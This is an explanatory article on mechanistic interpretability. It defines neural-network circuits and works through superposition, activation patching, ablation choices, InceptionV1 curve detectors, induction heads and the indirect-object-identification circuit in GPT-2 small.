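# What a circuit is in a neural network, and whether a task has only one

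## Neural networks as graphs, and how their parts are tested

A circuit is a part of a neural network's computation that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour, such as detecting curves in an image or finishing a sentence with the right name. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers examine a trained network's internal numbers to work out what algorithm it has learned. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) first defined the term, for a network that classifies images, as a set of features joined by weights. Much of the later work is on language models. Both lines of work treat the network as a graph, and researchers mostly test a circuit by changing some of the graph's values while the network runs.

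### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In the image network that Olah and colleagues studied, that function is ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. A neuron's output, called its activation, varies with the input.

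The activations of a whole layer form a vector, with one coordinate per neuron. A direction in that space assigns a weight to each neuron, and the layer's activation along that direction is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 1. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the layer's activation is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The individual neurons correspond to the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Directions matter because a property of the input, such as the text being in French, may correspond to a mixture of neurons rather than a single one. Researchers call a direction that represents such a property a feature, but the term is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and thought it wiser not to commit to one too early.

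### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Some neurons stand for roughly one thing, but others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several different things. *Zoom In* describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When Olah and colleagues generated images to excite it, they got eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so the neuron is not responding to some subtle look that the three share. Polysemantic neurons make connections harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, 25 possible connections share a single weight. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues that found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

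The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but when n is large it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes interference, because a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it.

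Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. The networks represented only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but represented more when the features were sparse, meaning zero on most inputs.

A small example shows why sparsity matters. Suppose five features are represented by directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and only one feature is active, with value 1. The reading along its own direction is 1, the readings along the two neighbouring directions are 0.31, and those along the two far directions are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU leaves only the active feature above zero, at 0.69, which is correct except for being a bit too small. If two features 144 degrees apart are active together, however,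 both of their readings fall to zero, and the inactive feature between them reads 0.31. The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active together in this way. If the two axes of the plane are neurons, and the first neuron points along the first feature, that neuron has a positive activation for three unrelated features out of the five.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that rotation can have the same effect. If a layer of two neurons represents two perpendicular features at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition, though both superposition and rotation make the single neuron a doubtful unit of analysis.

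### The transformer in brief

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in the way most circuit research has since adopted. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector. Each position in the text has its own running sum, called the residual stream, which starts with that token's vector. Every later part of the model takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it.

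Those parts come in two kinds. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives the current position and each earlier one a weight, takes information from their streams in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block is an ordinary layer of neurons that works on each position separately, typically with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each layer of the transformer consists of several attention heads in parallel, followed by one MLP block. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers in the field still use as their standard test model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

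Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever a head in the first layer adds is still there in the tenth layer unless another component cancels it. So any component can feed any later one directly.

### Drawing the computation as a graph

A computational graph is a drawing of the network in which nodes compute values and edges carry a value from one node to another. Here is one small enough to work by hand. It has an input node x, three inner nodes A, B and C, and an output node y:

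- A = x + 3
- B = 2x
- C = ReLU(A + B − 4)
- y = B + C

The six edges run from x to A, x to B, A to C, B to C, B to y, and C to y. The edge from B to y bypasses C, much as a head's output in the residual stream bypasses the layers in between. For x = 2, the values are A = 5, B = 4, C = 5 and y = 9.

A subgraph is any selection of these nodes and edges, such as the chain from x through B to y. Even in this small graph, there are 64 ways to keep or drop the six edges. A circuit is a subgraph that someone claims produces a particular behaviour.

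The nodes in a transformer's graph are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, but the mathematics doesn't require that choice. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) represented the same five models as graphs in two ways. The graphs had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes were attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they were individual MLP neurons.

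### Activation patching

To find out which nodes matter, researchers intervene by overwriting a node's value in the middle of a run and seeing what happens to the output. Observing the values alone is not enough. In the small network, A and B both rise with x, so both correlate with the output regardless of how much each contributes to it.

The standard form of this is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers choose a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour, such as "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome", and a corrupted prompt that differs only in the respect of interest, such as "The Louvre is in". They run the model on both prompts and save the activations. They then run it on the clean prompt again, replacing one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run, and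 measure how far the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for every component.

The corrupted prompt determines which parts of the model the experiment can find. The Louvre prompt reveals the parts that deal with the landmark. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would reveal the parts that deal with language, but it might miss the parts that recall the fact, since the model may recall it the same way in both runs.

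Patching works in two directions. Putting corrupted values into a clean run ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting clean values into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give the same component different scores. Let x = 2 be the clean input of the small network and x = 0 the corrupted one, for which A = 3, B = 0, C = 0 and y = 0. Noising A means running on x = 2 with A set to 3, and the output falls from 9 to 7, a loss of 2. Denoising A means running on x = 0 with A set to 5, and the output rises from 0 to 1. The second effect is smaller because the ReLU in C clips part of it when B is zero.

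An experimenter can also patch a single edge. If the whole node B is patched, both C and y receive its corrupted value, and the output drops from 9 to 1. If only the edge from B to C is patched, y still receives the clean value, and the output drops from 9 to 5. Patching an edge disturbs fewer pathways than patching the whole node, so it supports a more exact claim.

### Three ways to remove a node

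Overwriting a value in order to remove what it contributes is called ablation. The awkward part is that a network has no setting for "absent". Something has to go in the node's place, and three choices are common:

- Zero ablation puts in zero.
- Mean ablation puts in the node's average activation over some set of inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in the node's activation on another input. It is the same operation as noising with a corrupted prompt.

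They give three different answers when applied to node A on the input x = 2, where the mean is over x = 0, 1 and 2 and the resampled value comes from x = 0.

| Replacement | A | C | Output y | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Resample | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

A researcher who keeps every node whose removal has an effect of at least 3 would include A in the circuit after zero ablation but not after the other two. Since A = x + 3, zero ablation removes both the input-dependent part and the constant 3, while mean and resample ablation keep the constant. The result of mean ablation also depends on which inputs are averaged. Averaging A over x = 0 to 4 instead gives 5, the same as its clean value, so A appears to do nothing.

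Mean and resample ablation can also give different results when a researcher averages over many resampled inputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of different activations. When x = 0, setting A to its mean of 4 leaves the output at 0. Setting A to 3, 4 and 5 in turn gives outputs of 0, 0 and 1, an average of one third.

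The same thing happens in actual transformers. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler, not training, so its algorithm is known exactly. One edge, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries the position of each token, and positions are the same for every input. The circuit must include that edge under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, because the resampled replacement carries identical positions. Miller and colleagues conclude, rightly it seems, that the ablation is part of the definition of the task, so somebody has to decide whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

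A second difficulty is that the replacement value can itself cause damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of the information that the component carried, from spoofing, in which the inserted value gives the rest of the network false information or puts it in a state that never arose in training. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant that hurts performance least. They tested it on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% of the damage caused by zero ablation, 17.7% of that caused by resample ablation and 33.0% of that caused by mean ablation. The best constant must by construction do no worse than the other methods, so only the size of the gap is informative. It suggests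 that, on these prompts, most of the damage measured by the usual methods did not come from losing the component's information.

Some conclusions depend less on the replacement value. When Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, the drops in accuracy from removing whole circuits of heads and MLP blocks correlated at 0.97 between the two methods. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check on Llama-3.1-8B: removing the five heads most important for a set of school mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference smaller than the spread between random subsamples of the problems. These experiments remove whole groups of parts chosen for their importance and measure accuracy. The replacement value can more easily change the result when researchers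 are deciding whether one borderline node belongs in a circuit.

Programming mistakes can matter more than any of this. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited code that was supposed to zero one head of GPT-2 small at a time. The code instead zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the model had mixed the heads, which removed part of every head's contribution. On a copying task, the faulty scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

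### Two open questions

All of these techniques require a graph, and the researcher has to choose its nodes. A forum question titled *What is a circuit?* describes the two main options. A circuit can be a set of network parts that ablation shows to be responsible for a task, or a sequence of operations on features. Li and Subramani found that the choice of nodes affects how much circuits overlap across tasks. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were largely the same from task to task, while circuits made of neurons overlapped only between closely related tasks.

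Researchers also routinely speak of "the" circuit for a behaviour. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, object that this assumes a single stable circuit for each model and task. The two questions to settle are therefore what the nodes should be and whether, once they are fixed, a behaviour corresponds to one subgraph or many.

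## The first definition: features joined by weights

For Olah and colleagues, the nodes of a circuit were features. *Zoom In* is an essay more than a report of an experiment, and it puts forward three claims:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously and understand.
- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

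Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative, and meant them partly as descriptions of networks and partly as advice on how to study them. They borrowed the format from the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

### What the definition includes and leaves out

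The essay defines a circuit as "a computational subgraph of a neural network", consisting of a set of features and the weighted edges between them in the original network. In the glossary's more exact definition, each node is a neuron or a direction, and two nodes have an edge between them if they are in adjacent layers. An edge between two neurons has the network's own weight. An edge between two directions n₁ and n₂ has the weight n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights from one layer to the next.

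Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first neuron of the earlier layer has weights of 2 and −1 to the two later neurons, and the second has weights of 0 and 3. The direction (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier layer then has a weight of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2 to the first later neuron and 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 1.8 to the second. Its weight to the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the later layer is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.16.

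This definition includes no task, dataset or score. Later researchers added the task, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) traces how the term also widened from features to network components in general. Under the 2020 wording, ten neurons picked at random from adjacent layers would count as a circuit. In practice, Olah and colleagues chose small groups of strongly connected features, often fewer than a dozen, whose weights made sense to them.

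An advantage of this omission is that a researcher can describe such a circuit without choosing prompts or an ablation method, because weights stay the same for every input. But the definition gives no way to tell whether a circuit is complete, or which of two overlapping circuits is better.

### Reading curve detection off the weights

The best-studied example comes from InceptionV1, a convolutional network, which applies the same neurons at every position of a grid laid over the image. The connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the earlier neuron fires at one of these positions, it excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

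The curve detectors are neurons in an early layer, mixed3b. They respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a particular orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers.

Olah and colleagues looked at the 5 × 5 grid of weights between one simple curve detector and one full detector of the same orientation. The strong positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve that the full detector detects, and the weights around the arc are zero or slightly negative. So the full detector gets the most excitation when the simple detector fires at every point along the arc. For a simple detector of the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. If the two orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are stronger on the side of the arc where the match is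 better. The pattern rotates with the orientation of the full detector.

From this one can write a rule: at each point along the arc, add the evidence for a short curve with a similar tilt and subtract the evidence for one with the opposite tilt. It seems fair to call this an algorithm, because it is a procedure over named quantities, someone could program it, and a researcher could use it to predict the effect of editing a weight. Nobody could write this rule from the 25 numbers without knowing what the two neurons detect.

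The reading simplifies the network by multiplying two successive convolutions into one grid of weights, which ignores a ReLU. Olah and colleagues also left out what they called a long tail of smaller connections to other features. They did not report how much of a curve detector's activation comes from the connections they kept.

### Dog heads and cars

A second circuit spans four layers and recognises dog heads. InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with about a hundred kinds of dog, and many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. Over three layers, two mirrored pathways process left-facing and right-facing heads separately. The neurons in each pathway inhibit those in the other, which sharpens the contrast between the two cases. The last neurons in the circuit have positive weights from both pathways, so they respond to a head facing either way. Olah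 and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

The weights show that the network doesn't rely only on neurons that respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, which would be a much cruder solution. For example, the head detector excites a neuron for a head with a neck only on the side where the head should be. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk, Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the model to misclassify animals facing right. This intervention is some evidence that the model uses the pathway, although *Zoom In* notes that more direct connections also run from the parts of a head to the later head detectors.

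In the car circuit, one neuron in a middle layer, mixed4c, detects cars. Window detectors excite it at the top of its receptive field, and wheel detectors excite it at the bottom. Its output goes to several neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs, and that layer has no similarly clean car neuron. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that polysemantic neurons are in some sense deliberate, because the network already had a pure car feature and then mixed it with others. They called this superposition.

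The car feature in the later layer is a direction across several neurons. If the nodes are single neurons, this part of the graph seems to show a car detector feeding dog detectors, which explains nothing. The definition allows a direction to be a node, but Olah and colleagues had no general method for finding such directions.

### Does a curve detector detect curves?

Since the algorithm depends on the names of the neurons, much of the work went into checking those names. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for the curve detectors. Four concern how the neurons respond:

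- Images that a computer optimises to excite them contain curves.
- The photographs that excite them most contain curves too.
- Drawn curves excite them at the expected orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly.
- As an image rotates, one detector gradually stops firing and the next one starts.

The other three arguments come from circuits. The incoming weights implement curve detection, later neurons that use the detectors respond to curved shapes such as circles and spirals, and weights set by hand can reproduce the behaviour.

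In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran the response tests in detail on the ten curve neurons of mixed3b, focusing on one. Without seeing that neuron's activations, Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves of an opposing orientation. Strong activations matched the curve label well. Simple drawings of curves raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average.

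Weak activations are harder to explain. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the images that excited it weakly. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. They attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, because visualising what had excited the neuron often revealed a faint curve that the labeller had missed. This explanation may well be right, but it relies on the network being tested to correct the human labels. The evidence is very strong that curves make this neuron fire and that its strong activations indicate curves, but it is weaker on whether the neuron has a minor second function.

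### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

The most demanding check was to build curve detectors without copying InceptionV1's weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the network builds curves from edges and lines, then used those ideas to set the weights of an artificial version. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as InceptionV1's did, across a range of radii and orientations.

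The handmade detectors work, which would be unlikely if the reading of the weights were badly wrong. This is good evidence that the inferred rules are sufficient for detecting curves, but it doesn't show that they capture everything the natural neurons do. The handmade detectors work less well on varied colours and textures, which suggests that some of the omitted weights matter.

### The features have to come first

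In the same talk, Olah described reverse engineering as two steps: understand all the neurons correctly, then understand the weights that connect them. At the time, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. Their coverage was about 80% in the early layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) attributes the limits of early circuits work in the later layers to the number of polysemantic neurons there.

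Even for the curve detectors, the choice of nodes turned out to be unsettled. The ten neurons leave gaps between their preferred orientations, and some other neurons respond to curves in two very different orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to search for features that are mixtures of neurons, and found additional curve detectors that fill several of the gaps. The autoencoder split one of the double-curve neurons mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. The leftover feature shrank as Gorton strengthened the penalty that keeps features sparse.

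In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, went further and questioned whether a curve feature is a single direction. They fitted a block of 16 dimensions that stays active for curves of every orientation, and the position inside the block gives the orientation. Three periodic components, which repeat once, twice and three times per full turn, account for 89% of the block's variance as a curve rotates. Fel and colleagues conclude that the individual neurons and Gorton's features are fragments of one continuous representation. If so, the same weights could give a graph with ten curve nodes, several more, or just one, depending on how the researcher divides up the layer. This would make circuits hard to count even in the example that researchers have studied most closely.

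In language models, the first step was the main obstacle. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares a weight to a line of code, which makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables represent. The paper reports that polysemantic neurons were an especially severe problem in transformers. In blinded tests, a person could quickly find a clear explanation for only 35% of MLP neurons. Changing the activation function raised that share to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. There was evidence that the change worked partly by hiding other features.

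The residual stream is even harder to start from, because one can rotate its coordinates, along with the weight matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by studying small models with attention heads but no MLP blocks, whose computation they could rewrite without referring to the intermediate activations. The nonlinearity in MLP blocks prevents that rewriting, and those blocks hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach needed to be "significantly rethought" for language models.

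### Universality is about recurrence

The universality hypothesis predicts that a newly trained vision model will contain curve detectors too, with similar weights leading into them. Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50) and the same low-level features in models trained on a different set of photographs.

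They found high-low frequency detectors in the same four networks. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and coarse patterns on the other, which often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports fifteen of them in one layer of InceptionV1. The researchers had not expected such a feature, so its recurrence across networks is harder to dismiss as people finding what they were looking for.

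Some neuroscientists suggested to Olah and colleagues that animal brains might also contain high-low frequency detectors. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) have since described neurons with an encouraging but loose resemblance to these detectors. Many neurons in the mouse's visual cortex respond to a texture in one part of their receptive field and a fixed pattern in the other, and about three-quarters of the sampled neurons prefer finer detail in the texture part.

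All of this evidence concerns features. To show that circuits recur, researchers would have to match features across several layers of different models and find the same weights connecting those features, which Olah and colleagues had not yet done.

Even if they had, it would not follow that a model has only one circuit for each behaviour. Two models might share two circuits that do the same job, which would make the circuits universal but not unique. Or each model might have a single circuit that differs from the other's. The 2020 definition can't settle how many circuits a behaviour has, because it doesn't mention behaviours. Counting them requires specifying the behaviour and a standard for when a subgraph accounts for it. For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of firing, though they did not understand many of the smaller weights. The later dog-head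 detectors, by contrast, receive input both through the mirrored pathways and through direct connections that bypass them. Either route satisfies the definition, and so do both together.

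## The transformer definition: components and what they write

Researchers who moved from image networks to transformers had no reliable list of features to use as nodes, so they used components, which they could list because the architecture fixes the number of attention heads and MLP blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage and colleagues) showed how to connect these components in a graph. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) then defined a circuit as a part of such a graph that performs a given task.

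### The residual stream as a sum

At each position in the text, the residual stream starts as x₀, the embedding, which is a vector for the token and (in GPT-2) its position. Every head and MLP block adds a vector to it. If aᵢₕ is the output of head h in layer i, and mᵢ is the output of that layer's MLP block, the stream after the last layer is

x_final = x₀ + Σᵢ Σₕ aᵢₕ + Σᵢ mᵢ

This structure is hard to see in the usual code, which joins the outputs of a layer's heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that you get exactly the same result if you split the matrix into blocks, one per head, multiply each head's output by its block, and add the results.

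The input to a component in the middle of the model is the same sum, but it includes only the embedding and the outputs of earlier components. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the embedding is (1, 2), one head has added (3, 0) and one MLP block has added (0, −1). The stream is now (4, 1), so a later component that reads along the direction (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. Of this, 2.2 comes from the embedding, 1.8 from the head and −0.8 from the MLP block. Each share corresponds to an edge, and a researcher can patch one share without changing the others.

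Since every earlier output is a term in the sum, each component has an edge to every later one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* states the rule for a standard transformer. A head receives edges from everything in the layers before it, an MLP block also receives them from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives them from every component. For GPT-2 small, with the embedding as the input node, this gives 158 nodes and 11,611 edges.

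Many of these edges may have very little effect. Each head in GPT-2 small reads from and writes to 64-dimensional subspaces of the 768-dimensional residual stream, so two heads can use subspaces that hardly overlap. Multiplying one component's output weights by another's input weights gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which describe how strongly the second component reads what the first writes.

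The equations also omit layer normalisation. Before a component reads the stream, GPT-2 rescales it by a factor that depends on the whole sum, so a change to one term also slightly rescales all the others.

### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

The best-known small circuit in this graph consists of two heads. A head has three inputs. It computes a query from the stream at the current position, and a key and a value from the stream at each position up to the current one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position. Researchers say the head "attends" to positions with a high weight. The values hold the information the head moves.

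An earlier component can therefore affect a head through the head's queries, keys or values. Counting these as separate edges raises the total for GPT-2 small from 11,611 to 32,491.

Take a model with two layers of heads and no MLP blocks, and give it the text "red fox ran red". An induction head, as Elhage and colleagues named it, predicts "fox" as follows:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token into the stream. The stream at "fox" now also contains the information that "red" came before, the stream at "ran" that "fox" came before, and so on.
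2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the last position from the current token, "red". It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. Only the key at "fox" matches.
3. The induction head copies the token at the matching position, which raises the logit of "fox".

If a match scores 4 and every other position scores 0, the standard formula gives "fox" a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 0.95. Without the shift by one position, the keys would come from the tokens themselves, the query would match both occurrences of "red", and the head would predict "red" again.

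Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing common phrases doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. They also checked the weights for two expected properties. The part that compares queries with keys should match a token with itself, and the part that moves information should raise the logit of whatever token it copies. A summary statistic for both properties put all the induction heads at the extreme end, though Elhage and colleagues were not sure it was the best measure.

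They later found a programming error in the diagram of which heads feed which. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also take input from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head circuit is a simplification even for this small model.

The nodes were now attention heads, but much of the evidence came from the weights, as it had for the curve detectors. The circuit also didn't depend on a particular set of prompts.

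### The indirect object identification task

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generated prompts from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects.

Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name scored higher than the repeated name in 99.3% of cases, and its average probability was 49%.

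This measure covers only part of what the model does with such a sentence. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* notes that the measure assumes the model will predict one of the earlier names. It doesn't show whether a word such as "the" scores higher than both names.

Wang and colleagues treated the model as a computational graph M and defined a circuit as "a subgraph of M responsible for some behavior (such as completing the IOI task)", so a head belongs to a circuit only relative to a behaviour. To measure whether a subgraph was responsible, they ablated every head outside it and examined the model's logits.

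Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over a second set of prompts, each containing three different names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". These prompts keep the grammar but have no correct answer. Averaging over the IOI prompts would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, because that is true of all of them. So the circuit depends on the IOI prompts, the replacement prompts and the choice of logit difference as the measure.

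### The 26 heads

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, which measures one head's effect on a chosen receiver, excluding any effect that passes through other heads. They gave the sending head its activation from a three-name prompt, held all the other heads at their original activations, and recorded the receiver's resulting value. They then reran the model with only the receiver set to that value and measured the drop in logit difference.

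Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out for their direct positive effect on the logits (9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero). Wang and colleagues called them name movers. They attend to the correct name with an average weight of 0.59, and they copy what they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed the stream at a name through a name mover's weights, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

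That left the question of why these heads attend to "Mary" more than to "John". Path patching into their queries led to four heads in layers 7 and 8, which Wang and colleagues called S-inhibition heads (S for subject). Patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Another step back led to heads that are active at the second "John" and detect the repetition. The full circuit has seven classes, listed here roughly in the order in which information flows through them:

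| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
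| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final "to" | Varies | Mostly takes over if the name movers are missing |

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues counted a head separately at each token position, so the circuit makes up 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

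Together, the roles form an algorithm a person could follow: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The negative name movers don't fit this algorithm. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the penalty during training when a prediction is wrong.

### How well the circuit performs

The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, or about 3.1 out of 3.56, with all the other heads ablated. Stricter tests for missing and unnecessary heads revealed gaps in the account.

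The 26 heads didn't reach 87% on their own, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running. When they ablated every MLP block after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model preferred "John". Ablating only the first MLP block had a similar effect. The heads therefore account for how information moves between positions, but they can't perform the task without the MLP blocks.

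Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. They took prompts in which John and Mary go to the store and John then gives something away, and inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two events. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting repetition, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

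The same experiment shows how much the account depends on its dataset. On the altered prompts, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the original analysis doesn't cover. In a 2023 note added to Elhage and colleagues' paper, Olah similarly cautioned that the IOI circuit had only been analysed on "a narrow sub-distribution".

### The two definitions side by side

Wang and colleagues described their definition as coarser than the one in *Zoom In*. The two differ on four points:

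| | Feature definition (2020) | Component definition (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| What a node is | A neuron or direction that represents a property of the input | A part of the architecture, such as an attention head |
| What an edge carries | One number, the earlier feature's activation times a weight | A vector, the earlier component's output |
| What researchers mainly examine | Weights | Activations, and the effects of changing them |
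| Whether it is relative to a dataset | No | Yes |

The contrast in the last two rows is less sharp in practice. Olah and colleagues needed many images to establish that a neuron detects curves, though the circuit they then drew used only weights. Wang and colleagues used weights to confirm that the name movers copy names. The induction circuit falls between the two definitions, since its nodes are heads but much of the evidence for it comes from weights.

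The last row partly reflects where the circuits end. Nanda's glossary calls the induction and IOI circuits end-to-end because they run from the model's input to its output. The curve circuits end at a neuron, so a researcher can ask what makes that neuron fire without choosing a task for the whole network. Studying a circuit that ends at a language model's logits requires choosing a task, because almost every component affects the logits on some text.

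### What component nodes gain and lose

The main advantage of this definition is that the nodes are known in advance. Wang and colleagues could find that head 9.9 matters for IOI before working out what it does, whereas Olah and colleagues had to understand two neurons before they could interpret the weight between them. Rotating the residual stream also stops being a problem, because rotation changes the coordinates of every term in the sum but never mixes one head's output with another's.

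The drawback is that the graph shows a component as one node even if it does several things. In the IOI study, for example, one of the duplicate token heads, 0.10, mostly attends to the current token on ordinary web text, and it attends to an earlier occurrence only when the token is a repeated name. Induction heads normally help to predict the token that followed last time, which would be "went" in the example. In the IOI circuit, their output instead gives later heads the position of the first "John", by a mechanism that Wang and colleagues didn't work out.

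A single edge can also carry several signals. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers both the identity of the repeated name and its position. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by patching in activations from specially altered sentences. Reversing only the position signal moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing only the identity signal lowered it to 1.77. Position matters more, but the component graph can't show this because both signals travel along the same edges.

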